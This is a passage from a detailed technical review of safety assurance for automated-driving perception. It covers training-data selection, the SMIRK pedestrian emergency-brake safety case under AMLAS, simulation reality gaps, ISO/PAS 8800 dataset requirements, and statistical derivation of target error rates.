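2. A vision-language model looked at 32 frames from each of the 5,258 clips still in the pool and filled in 27 fields, such as lighting and whether another car cut in. People reviewed the candidates. They kept every clip with an accident or breakdown and nearly every one with an emergency vehicle, but only a few with roadworks.
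3. SparseDrive turned each clip into an embedding. The team looked for clips that were far from the existing training data but close to scenes in which the model had failed.

Removing duplicates left 1,400 clips, or 14% of the pool. The second method caught differences that the first could not. For example, two clips both counted as "accelerating, straight", but in one the car waited at a traffic signal while a stopped truck blocked its view, and in the other it let pedestrians cross.

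The selection was more systematic than a search for interesting footage, but its benefit is unknown because Lim and colleagues did not compare the 1,400 clips with 1,400 random ones. All three methods also depended on other models' output, so if the labelling software missed a pedestrian, the clip went into a category without pedestrians. Choosing training clips that resemble failed test scenes makes those scenes a less independent test.

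The team appears to have trained on its validation scenes, which would be a more direct overlap. It lists 1,761 training scenes and 441 validation scenes for the stage in which the model learned by driving in the simulator. The first part of that stage ran 12 times through 2,202 scenes, exactly the sum of the two. If the validation scenes were included, a score on them would no longer be an independent test.

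### The crashes that no car records

Gaps in training data can cause driving errors. One automotive participant told Gopinath and colleagues that an uneven mix of regions in the training data had led to a directional bias in the model's driving. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found that 647 papers had introduced real driving datasets, covering nearly 50 countries, but that research concentrates on a few datasets from a handful of cities. When they ran the end-to-end model Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings from Northern Europe in bad weather and from India, it misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users mattered. They showed selected failures and gave no error rate, so the result doesn't establish how often such failures happen.

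A product owner who analyses data from car fleets said that the most severe crashes destroy the hardware that records data, so more driving cannot fill the gap. The team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack data on the 10% of crashes that, by the participant's estimate, include 95% of the fatal ones. US senators raised a similar concern about Tesla's crash data.

Missing recordings can greatly distort a risk estimate. If 10,000 recorded crashes are 90% of the total, about 1,111 are missing. Suppose 100 of the 11,111 crashes were fatal, but only five of those were recorded. The recordings would give a fatality rate of 0.05%, while the true rate would be 0.9%. The team would underestimate the rate eighteenfold, and recording another 10,000 crashes with the same hardware would not correct the error.

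The gap affects training as well as statistics. A model trained on the surviving recordings learns mostly from near misses and milder crashes, in which someone braked in time or the speed was low. Engineers can simulate severe crashes, but they then have to assume how those crashes unfold, which the lost recordings would have shown. Police reconstructions and data recovered from wrecks could supply some of that information. The participant's percentages are one person's estimate and may not hold for a fleet that uploads data before or during a crash.

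### A safety argument without an object list

With a separate detector, engineers can set a limit on how often it may miss a pedestrian within 20 metres and check that limit on labelled images. Without a tested object list, they can't do this, and have to base the safety case on claims about what the car does, such as that it stops when someone steps out from behind a van, in the rain and at night. The evidence for these claims has to come from driving through such situations.

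*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents templates for safety arguments. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in images and written instructions and outputs driving actions, often with an explanation in words. The researchers worked with SimLingo, a camera-only model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They began with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use. They listed five functions of the system and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes or reversing, and asked what could go wrong in each.

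Passengers can give such a car instructions, which creates a hazard that older systems did not have. An instruction to reverse may be harmless on an empty road but deadly with a child behind the car. One template is for arguing, situation by situation, that the system rejects dangerous instructions. The other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones, because a car that refuses every instruction never reaches its destination. To support the second template, the researchers extended the hazard analysis to include safe events, which the usual method leaves out.

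The resulting safety case assumes the CARLA simulator, a single camera and randomly behaving traffic, so it does not support claims about driving on real roads. One of its goals is that SimLingo processes camera information properly, which is much harder to check than a limit on missed pedestrians. Yu and colleagues leave the handling of uncertainty and inconsistencies between vision and language to future work.

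A safety case for a commercial end-to-end system relies more on the development process. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies its method to the system of the British company Wayve, where one of the seven researchers works. It divides development into 15 steps and examines the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment of each, which gives at least 150 parts to argue. The evidence for the data is a report that scores the dataset against the ODD. The evidence for testing includes the testers' CVs and a check of their qualifications.

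Such evidence can show that competent people followed a sound process, but not how often the car fails to stop. The argument also replaces "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", supported by a claim that the requirements are complete and correct. Writing a complete specification was already difficult for recognising a pedestrian, and this one has to cover all of driving.

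### Closed-loop tests and object outputs

Losing the object list may matter less than it seems, because engineers can test the whole car. In a closed-loop test, the model's own steering and braking determine what its cameras capture next, so small errors can build up as they would on a road. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* attributes a common drop in performance between open-loop and closed-loop tests to causal confusion, so closed-loop tests can reveal faults that tests on recorded data miss. Closed-loop results also bear directly on the safety claim, with no need for an argument linking a detector's score to a crash.

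Simulator tests do find failures. Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. TransFuser++ completed 67% of them without a penalty, and the rule-based program it was trained to imitate completed 92%. The model in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), which uses its own perception to guide training, completed 49%. These results for research models in a simulator do not transfer to cars on sale. Even if a model completed all 220 routes, and the routes were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1.4% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

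Engineers can also have an end-to-end model output objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reports that a separate safety layer can use intermediate results from TransFuser++, although TransFuser++'s designers had not planned for that. Lim and colleagues' model chooses among 8,192 possible paths and uses its own detections to lower the scores of those that would hit something within the first second or leave the road. If too few paths pass, the model still considers some that failed. The team acknowledges that the filter cannot respond to objects the model does not detect, and that the planner can run a red light because its training labels did not cover traffic lights.

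According to the August 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the public evidence for end-to-end systems still consists mainly of benchmark results, and practical systems will probably need separate software that monitors or limits the learned planner. Mathematical proofs of how these systems behave are at an early stage. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) calculates the range within which a network's steering is guaranteed to stay when visibility worsens by a given amount, then uses vehicle dynamics to relate that single-frame range to a moving car. The method covers conditions between those that engineers have driven in, provided that its mathematical model of fog or glare is accurate.

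A network's object list is useful evidence only if its planned path depends on that list. The network can report a pedestrian correctly in one output and plan a path that ignores them in another. Engineers can test for this by removing the pedestrian from the planner's input, as Guo and colleagues did with SparseDrive, and checking whether the path changes. If it stays the same when the pedestrian is directly ahead, a low miss rate is weak evidence that the car will brake.

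## SMIRK: a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake

A car with a separate pedestrian detector allows a more direct safety argument than one with an end-to-end model, but few such arguments are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. The team, from a Swedish research institute and several engineering firms, also released the code, test reports and 185 GB of labelled images.

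### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, software passes the latest camera image to a detector, a small version of YOLOv5. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. Rules then filter out physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

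The ODD is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The team chose such a narrow ODD so that it could finish the safety case.

SMIRK's safety argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a development process with templates for the argument.

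1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable limits on performance and robustness.
3. Data: they write dataset requirements and build three sets, for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: developers train the network and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verification: engineers test it on the verification data, which must have had no influence on development.
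6. Deployment: they put the network into the whole system and test that.

If something fails at one stage, the engineers return to an earlier one. Each stage ends with a claim and the evidence for it, and together the stages require 34 documents, datasets and other items.

### From a hazard to a dataset requirement

The partners identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas nobody can counteract an unwanted emergency stop. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, therefore treats ghost braking as the main hazard. That ranking assumes an attentive driver, although an emergency brake is most useful when the driver is not paying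 attention.

The system requirement covers both hazards because SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The team split this into two requirements for the machine-learning component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away, and "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

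The team then set numerical limits, including a miss rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres and at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the detector must not miss a pedestrian more than once. It must also find pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, a figure taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team adapted most of the other limits from earlier research and checked in simulation that they worked. It did not calculate how many missed frames would lead to a collision.

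At 70 km/h, the car covers 50 metres in about 26 frames. With a 7% miss rate spread evenly over all pedestrians, the system would miss a pedestrian in about two of those frames, which is probably harmless. But if the misses are concentrated on one kind of person, the car could fail to brake for that person at all. The team's traceability matrix links the 7% limit to one dataset requirement, that the images represent every type of pedestrian in the ODD.

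That is one of 20 dataset requirements, which the team grouped under four criteria.

| Criterion | Examples of what the data must contain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images like those from the car's own camera, on roads within the ODD, with no more than one pedestrian | Reviews of the code that generates the images, and a manual check of a sample |
| Complete | Pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, at every angle, partly hidden, and from standing still to running at 15 km/h | Plots of distances, positions and box shapes |
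| Balanced | Fair representation by sex and age; images with and without pedestrians | Shares compared with Swedish population and accident figures |
| Accurate | Boxes that contain the whole person and are at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | Labels that the simulator computes, and a manual check of a sample |

### Eight figures and 4,928 scenes

The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures: three women and three men in different clothes, a boy, and a male road worker. It had no girls or female road workers. The team treated these eight figures as the full range of pedestrians in the ODD, so the data is complete only relative to that catalogue.

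Scripts placed each figure in 616 scenes. In most, the figure crossed the road from the left or right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the rest, it walked towards or away from the car. The team also made 100 scenes with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to test for ghost braking.

The team assigned each pedestrian figure to only one dataset to keep training and test images apart. The detector trained on two men and one woman. The internal test used another woman and another man, and the verification set used a third woman, the boy and the road worker. This separation is stricter than in many driving datasets, but it leaves only three figures in the verification set. The set's 208,884 images come from 1,888 scripted scenes, so they carry far less information than the same number of independent images would. Engineers from a different company than the one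 that led the development ran the verification.

Parts of SMIRK's data evidence are weak. The speed requirement includes pedestrians who are standing still, but the scripts use only speeds of 1 to 4 metres per second, and a plot of bounding-box shapes cannot reveal that standing people are missing. The test for partly hidden people covers only those cut off by the edge of the image, who appear in about 0.5% of the verification images. The dataset as a whole is 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children, close to the shares in fatal Swedish pedestrian accidents, but the training set has no children.

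### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The detector alone mistook simple shapes for pedestrians often enough to break the limit on false detections. SMIRK therefore has an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed form, here 1,024 numbers. It trains on the same images as the detector, so it should rebuild familiar things better than unfamiliar ones. SMIRK rejects an image if the mean squared error between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004.

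Suppose three pixels have brightness values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, and the autoencoder returns 0.45, 0.25 and 0.85. Each is off by 0.05, so the mean squared error is 0.0025 and SMIRK accepts the image. If each were off by 0.10, the error would be 0.01 and SMIRK would reject it.

The team first fed the autoencoder the whole camera image. It flagged night or heavy fog as unusual but missed a cone, because the background made up most of the picture. The working version uses only the part of the image inside the detected box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The autoencoder is unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, probably because few training images show people that close, so SMIRK switches it off at that range.

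SMIRK also never reverses a rejection, so if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a person once, SMIRK ignores that person for the rest of the approach. By contrast, if the detector misses someone in one frame, it can still detect them a tenth of a second later.

### The results, by person

These are the results on the verification set, with and without the autoencoder.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
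|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

With the autoencoder, SMIRK rejected all the simple shapes. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whose bounding boxes were too inaccurate to pass the IoU test, and braking for them would have been correct. The autoencoder also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

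Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row does not support this. The requirement as written allows at most 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, and the measured rate was 2.3%. The results section applies a limit of 3% instead.

The results by person show where the new misses came from. The figures cover all distances, and the verification set has one figure in each group.

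| Person | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Boy | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Road worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |

Borg and colleagues examined the results for the boy most closely. More than 90% of SMIRK's failures to detect him occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the range that the limits cover. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed him in only 0.8% of images.

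The road worker is the more serious case. The detector found him almost every time, but the autoencoder then rejected him about 2,500 times, always within 50 metres of the car. All three figures appeared in the same scenes, so he should account for about a third of the close images, which puts his miss rate within 50 metres at about 9%, above the 7% limit. The overall average doesn't show this because the limit applies to all three people together. Another requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

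The likely cause is the training data, which contains nobody in work clothes. The internal test did not reveal the problem. Its two figures wore clothes much like those in training, and the autoencoder added only 21 misses. The full dataset met the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, but the part used to train the autoencoder did not. The team could probably fix the problem by adding the worker to the training set, but would then need a new unfamiliar figure for testing.

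### Braking in the simulator

The model tests measured results image by image, so the team also tested the whole system. Six factors, such as the pedestrian's position and the car's speed, could be combined in 2,430 ways. The team chose 25 scenes that together covered every pair of values from different factors, added 13 scenes with simple shapes, and repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

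SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 basic pedestrian scenes. In one of the other two, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the person at almost full speed. Both collisions count as passes because the car is required only to brake, not to stop in time.

Four of the 25 scenes and their four altered copies used the road worker, and SMIRK braked in all eight. This does not rule out the problem in the image results, because a brake that failed for him in 9% of approaches would still succeed in all eight tests about 47% of the time.

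Borg and colleagues argue that the evidence shows the learned part of SMIRK is safe within its ODD, but they state that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle. One claim in the AMLAS template is that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. This is trivially true for SMIRK because both are the same simulator, but for a real car it would be one of the hardest claims to support. The published case is still useful because outsiders can trace each number and find errors such as the road worker's miss rate. The industrial partners feared liability from publication, so the team largely removed the record of which company had done what.

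### How far simulated images predict real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something simulated and its real counterpart, and notes that it can affect whether a test passes or fails. Surfaces, light, camera noise, backgrounds and the mix of objects in a scene can all differ. In SMIRK, the radar may also have made the task easier, because all pedestrians had the same radar signature and all shapes had the same simple spherical one.

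Borg and colleagues consider missing objects a particular problem. Their scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the detector had few chances to learn what is not a pedestrian. They found it essential to add images with cylinders to the training set. A real roadside has bins, posts and hedges. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) measured the effect of missing objects with roadside lidar. Its detectors learned from a digital twin, a simulated copy of a place, and two thirds of their confident pedestrian boxes on real validation data fell on street clutter that the twin lacked.

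The most useful measurement for a safety case compares the same detector's scores on simulated and real images. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) makes this comparison for an assembly-part detector trained only on synthetic images. The detector missed 1.5% of the parts in synthetic test images and 24.5% in real ones. Its precision fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, so the synthetic test predicted false alarms fairly well but greatly underestimated misses. The size of the gap may be quite different for pedestrians on a road.

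Driving studies more often measure how well a detector trained on synthetic images performs on real ones. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), a detector trained on simulator renderings reached an mAP of 0.069 on real images, compared with 0.376 for one trained on real images of the same scenes. When a generative model first made the renderings look realistic, a detector trained on them reached about 90% of the real-data score. This is a favourable case because the synthetic images reproduced real scenes that the team had already recorded.

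The choice of simulator matters too. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares detectors trained on different synthetic driving datasets and tested on real street images from Cityscapes. Average precision for pedestrians ranged from 0.277 to 0.616. Detectors trained on two of the four datasets scored zero for riders.

People cannot reliably judge by eye whether a simulation is good enough. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), people strongly preferred one method of adding fog to images as more realistic, but training on its images did not significantly improve detection.

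A better check is to run the same fixed network on matched pairs of real and simulated images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this with Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates drives from KITTI frame by frame along the same camera path. It tests three networks, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Because the networks are fixed, any difference in output comes from the images. Close agreement on such pairs would give engineers a reason to trust simulated scenes of the same kind that have no real counterpart.

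Without such a check, simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes. If the autoencoder rejects a simulated road worker, engineers can look for that specific weakness in real images, but an autoencoder that accepts him may still reject a real worker in a dirty jacket. Results can also depend on the simulator. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier work, where very similar tests in two simulators gave considerably different results.

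### AMLAS after SMIRK

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe uses of AMLAS in healthcare, aerospace and driving, and cite SMIRK as independent evidence of the method's benefits and limits. They illustrate AMLAS with a stop-sign detector that must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then express these requirements as one, an mAP of at least 0.90. This average could stay above 0.90 while the detector fails one of the requirements, so engineers have to show separately that it meets each one, as the researchers acknowledge.

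In the same example, the data has too few images of heavy rain, so synthetic ones are added. These fill the gap in the coverage table, but good results on them would not prove that the detector works in real rain. Paterson and colleagues list two open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, and how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective. The second applies to SMIRK, whose 20 dataset requirements seem sensible but come with no calculation of how much data each one needs.

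Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for the cost of producing the evidence, its reliance on manual work and the lack of tools to automate it. They also find that it focuses on development and does not fully address systems that keep learning after release. Yu and colleagues think earlier safety cases for learned components, including SMIRK, are hard to apply to newer driving models that follow written instructions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, using a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and unsafe zones.

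Another group at York, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), tried to supply the calculation that SMIRK lacks. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, they write that AMLAS gives only high-level guidance on this step. Their example is a car 1.8 metres wide that keeps itself centred in a 3.7-metre motorway lane. The probability of it leaving the safe area must be below one in 100 million per hour. They calculate from the lane's geometry that the car's estimated position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. They turn this into limits for the lane detector, including a precision above 0.995 and a miss rate below 9%.

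The safety argument is weakest where it sets the detector's required accuracy. Errors in video tend to persist from frame to frame, and when the researchers allow for this, the detector has to be right in at least 97.3% of frames. They settle on 88.9%, which allows about four times as many wrong frames. They cite test results and safeguards elsewhere in the car, but do not show how these make up the difference. They leave deriving dataset requirements from these limits to later work.

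## ISO/PAS 8800 and the legal rules on driving data

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, has given carmakers industry guidance since December 2024 on deciding what a dataset must contain for a learned component to be safe. The SMIRK team used a university method for the same task. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles, and adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that learn from data. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. Compliance is voluntary, and in February 2026 ISO listed the document for revision.

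ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe detailed methods. According to its introduction, the uses of AI in cars vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) likewise describes ISO/PAS 8800 as specifying what makers must achieve but leaving open how they verify and measure it.

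### The life of a dataset under ISO/PAS 8800

The process starts from AI safety requirements, which state what a learned component has to achieve for the vehicle to be safe. For example, a requirement might limit how often a detector misses pedestrians. Engineers then take the dataset through the stages below. The descriptions follow Abbaspour and colleagues' account of the document, and the examples are invented.

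| Stage | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Turn each AI safety requirement and each part of the ODD into checkable statements about data | The car drives at night, so the data must include pedestrians at night |
| Design | Choose between recorded, simulated and altered images, and plan the split | Record the place and weather of every drive |
| Implementation | Collect, generate, label and compress the images | Annotators label the night drives |
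| Safety analysis | Look for ways the data could lead to harm | Notice that the night images show no children |
| Verification | Check the dataset against its written requirements | Count the night images |
| Validation | Check that the dataset suits its intended use | Test whether a detector trained on it works on night roads in the ODD |
| Maintenance | Update the data as roads, vehicles and requirements change | Add e-scooters when a city allows them |

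Safety analysis accompanies the first three stages, and its findings become new requirements. It takes up about six of the roughly 16 pages that ISO devotes to data, compared with about one page each for verification and validation. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four methods. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each feature of the data. For "pedestrians at night", these might lead them to consider missing, scarce or mislabelled night scenes. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a single failure and traces its effects. System-theoretic process analysis examines how people and software control the process, and could reveal that nobody has the authority to stop a release after a bad audit.

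Engineers also check the dataset against nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means no data leakage between the training and test sets. Temporality concerns whether the data is out of date. Integrity concerns damage during processing, for example when a team compresses images to save storage. Abbaspour and colleagues advise compressing the training and test sets in the same way, but if the car's live images are not compressed that way too, the test will not reveal the mismatch.

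The researchers found only partial published evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness in KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and no evidence of independence for nuScenes and Waymo. Under their lenient rule, one documented mechanism was enough to count a property as covered, so a carmaker would have to do considerably more work before using any of the three in a safety case.

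### Links between the car and the images

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues emphasise in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for links in both directions between AI safety requirements and dataset requirements. Engineers can look up the data that supports a safety requirement. If an audit finds that annotators overlooked cyclists at dusk, engineers can also trace which claims about the vehicle are now in doubt. But a link does not establish that the data is sufficient. SMIRK's team had such a link for the system's limit on missed pedestrians, but the training set contained nobody in work clothes.

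The paper shows how AI safety requirements are derived from a hazard, using the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In the example, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. Under ISO 26262, the function gets no integrity level, partly because the driver remains responsible. The paper argues that it still needs analysis under ISO 21448, since the resulting crash could be severe and a driver may not always be able to prevent it.

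They then set limits for the software that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. At least 99% of its decisions must be correct, and it may make at most one wrong decision in ten hours. The second limit is much stricter. If the software decides five times a second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and at 99% accuracy 1,800 of them would be wrong.

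The researchers also suggest comparing the measured risk with a target for the whole car, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one wrong decision every ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the car meets the target only if at most one wrong decision in 1,000 leads to such an event. The researchers call their example a proof of concept, and it does not estimate how often wrong decisions lead to undesired events.

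### Ten thousand images and a 70% limit

Abbaspour and colleagues' paper on dataset safety shows how engineers might verify two dataset requirements for a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The training and validation sets must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated, and the dataset must include labelled pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden.

Engineers test the image count by sorting possible datasets into groups that should give the same result and testing a few from each group. Sets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images pass, and sets of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 fail. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fails, and the team learns that 1,500 images were never annotated. If the training software treated those images as empty scenes, the network would learn to ignore the people in them.

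Engineers test the 70% limit with values at the limit and just on either side of it. Pedestrians who are 69.8%, 69.9% and 70.0% hidden pass, and those who are 70.1% and 70.2% hidden fail. A sixth pedestrian is listed as 70.0% hidden but fails because that figure is wrong. Testing near a limit is a standard way to find software mistakes, such as a program that rejects values equal to the limit when it should accept them.

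These tests show that the checking software applies the written rules correctly and that no batch is missing, but not that the team wrote the right rules. For example, all 10,000 images could come from 100 clips recorded in one town in sunshine, in which case the cautious sample size would be 100. Abbaspour and colleagues write that reviewers make sure 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but give no calculation for this number.

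A dataset can also be "fully annotated" even if some objects in its images are unlabeled, because the test counts only the images that have labels. Every image in KITTI's training set has a label file, but the original labels omit 41.5% of the visible objects.

The 70% test requires more precision than annotators can reach, because they have to guess the size of the hidden part. Suppose 30 pixels of a person's height are visible above a parked car. An annotator who estimates the person's full height at 99 pixels gets 69.7% hidden, and one who estimates 101 pixels gets 70.3%, so a two-pixel difference between guesses decides whether the label passes.

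A maximum also does not ensure that the dataset contains difficult cases. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet the requirement. The requirement does not specify whether annotators should label someone who is 80% hidden.

A requirement derived from a safety target might instead call for a test set with at least 300 separate encounters with pedestrians who are 50% to 70% hidden. If the detector misses none of them, the test supports a miss rate of at most about 1%. The team would still have to explain why 1% is low enough.

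For validation, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest "error guessing", in which experienced engineers list likely mistakes. Their example is a network that takes shadows for obstacles. The team generates scenes with dangerous shadows and adds them to the test set. The method covers only mistakes that someone thinks of, and good results on generated shadows may not carry over to real ones.

### The ISO/IEC 5259 series

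ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also publish ISO/IEC 5259, a general series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. It applies to medical records as well as road images. The first part defines terms, and the second lists quality measures. Later parts cover managing data quality, the process for producing good data, including labelling, and oversight by an organisation's leaders.

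The second part of ISO/IEC 5259 covers balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity as well as accuracy and completeness. A team can use its measures to report what share of labels lack a weather attribute or how evenly images are spread across classes. The series sets no general pass marks because it defines data quality as meeting an organisation's own requirements. A team could use ISO/IEC 5259 to measure how well its data covers children at night and ISO/PAS 8800 to argue why it needs that coverage, but it would have to work out the required number itself.

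Ullrich and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that vehicle standards lagged behind general AI standards in addressing dependence on data and the full life cycle of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 appeared the following month, and its stages for datasets close part of that gap.

### Where the target error rates come from

The most substantial criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 comes from engineers who have taken an automated car to market. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) write that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. They say the existing standards don't explain how to do this for systems at Level 3 and above. Their paper describes how BMW and its partners assured the safety of a Level 3 system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at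 up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when asked.

ISO's introduction partly confirms this, since it places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and leaves it to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and related standards. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on deriving safety requirements for AI, including a passage on choosing thresholds, but engineers can use that chapter only after they know what the vehicle requires of the component.

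The gap matters less when a driver is watching. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, engineers can limit how hard the system steers so that the driver can correct any mistake. An acceptable rate might then be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a test fleet can measure directly. Without a driver as a fallback, the acceptable rate is so low that measuring it with road tests alone would take a large fleet many years.

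Their alternative starts from the injury rate of human drivers. In an invented example, people driving for a billion hours in comparable traffic cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries, a combined rate of 1.5 per ten million hours. The automated system must have a rate below that figure divided by a safety factor. Engineers then split the risk of each hazard into four parts.

injury rate = rate of the situation × chance that the system fails × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

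Suppose a maker allows one severe injury per billion hours of driving from collisions with pedestrians on the motorway. The car encounters a pedestrian there once every 10,000 hours, half of the system's failures lead to a collision, and a fifth of the collisions cause a severe injury. The system may then fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. To show this directly, the maker would need 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, which would take about 300 million hours of driving.

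Redundancy reduces the amount of data needed. Werling and colleagues consider a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the limited data, they add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same encounter is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the system only as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data.

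The result depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 takes place in conditions that make two sensors fail together, the system fails about ten times as often as calculated. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues make this assumption only for a first analysis. They then study how failures depend on shared conditions, simulate large numbers of driving situations under varying conditions, and check which uncertainties affect the result most. After release, they monitor the cars and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

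For a camera-only car, it is much harder to argue that the networks fail independently, because glare can affect several of them at once. A maker could still split the risk into parts, but this would reduce the amount of data needed by far less.

An annex to ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation that starts from an accepted number of collisions per distance, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Splitting the risk into parts makes it easy to calculate, according to the same paper, but overlooking a dependency between the parts can invalidate the result. Each part also needs its own margin of error. To be 95% confident overall, a team might estimate two factors at 97.5% confidence each, which takes more data than estimating either alone at 95%.

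The statistical approach justifies a dataset requirement and sets its size, such as 1,000 representative encounters for each sensor. It also shows how accurate the labels must be. The sensors in the example miss between 0.1% and 0.3% of pedestrians, but even the most careful relabelling of pedestrians in KITTI seemed to miss about 0.5%, so labels of that quality could not serve as ground truth for such a test. Engineers can label more accurately by using every sensor and the whole recording, because a pedestrian only has to be visible at some point in the encounter to be counted.

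### The EU's AI Act stops short of type-approved cars

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a general legal rule on labelled data. Providers of high-risk AI systems that learn from data must manage how they collect, label and clean it, and must check it for bias and gaps. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose.

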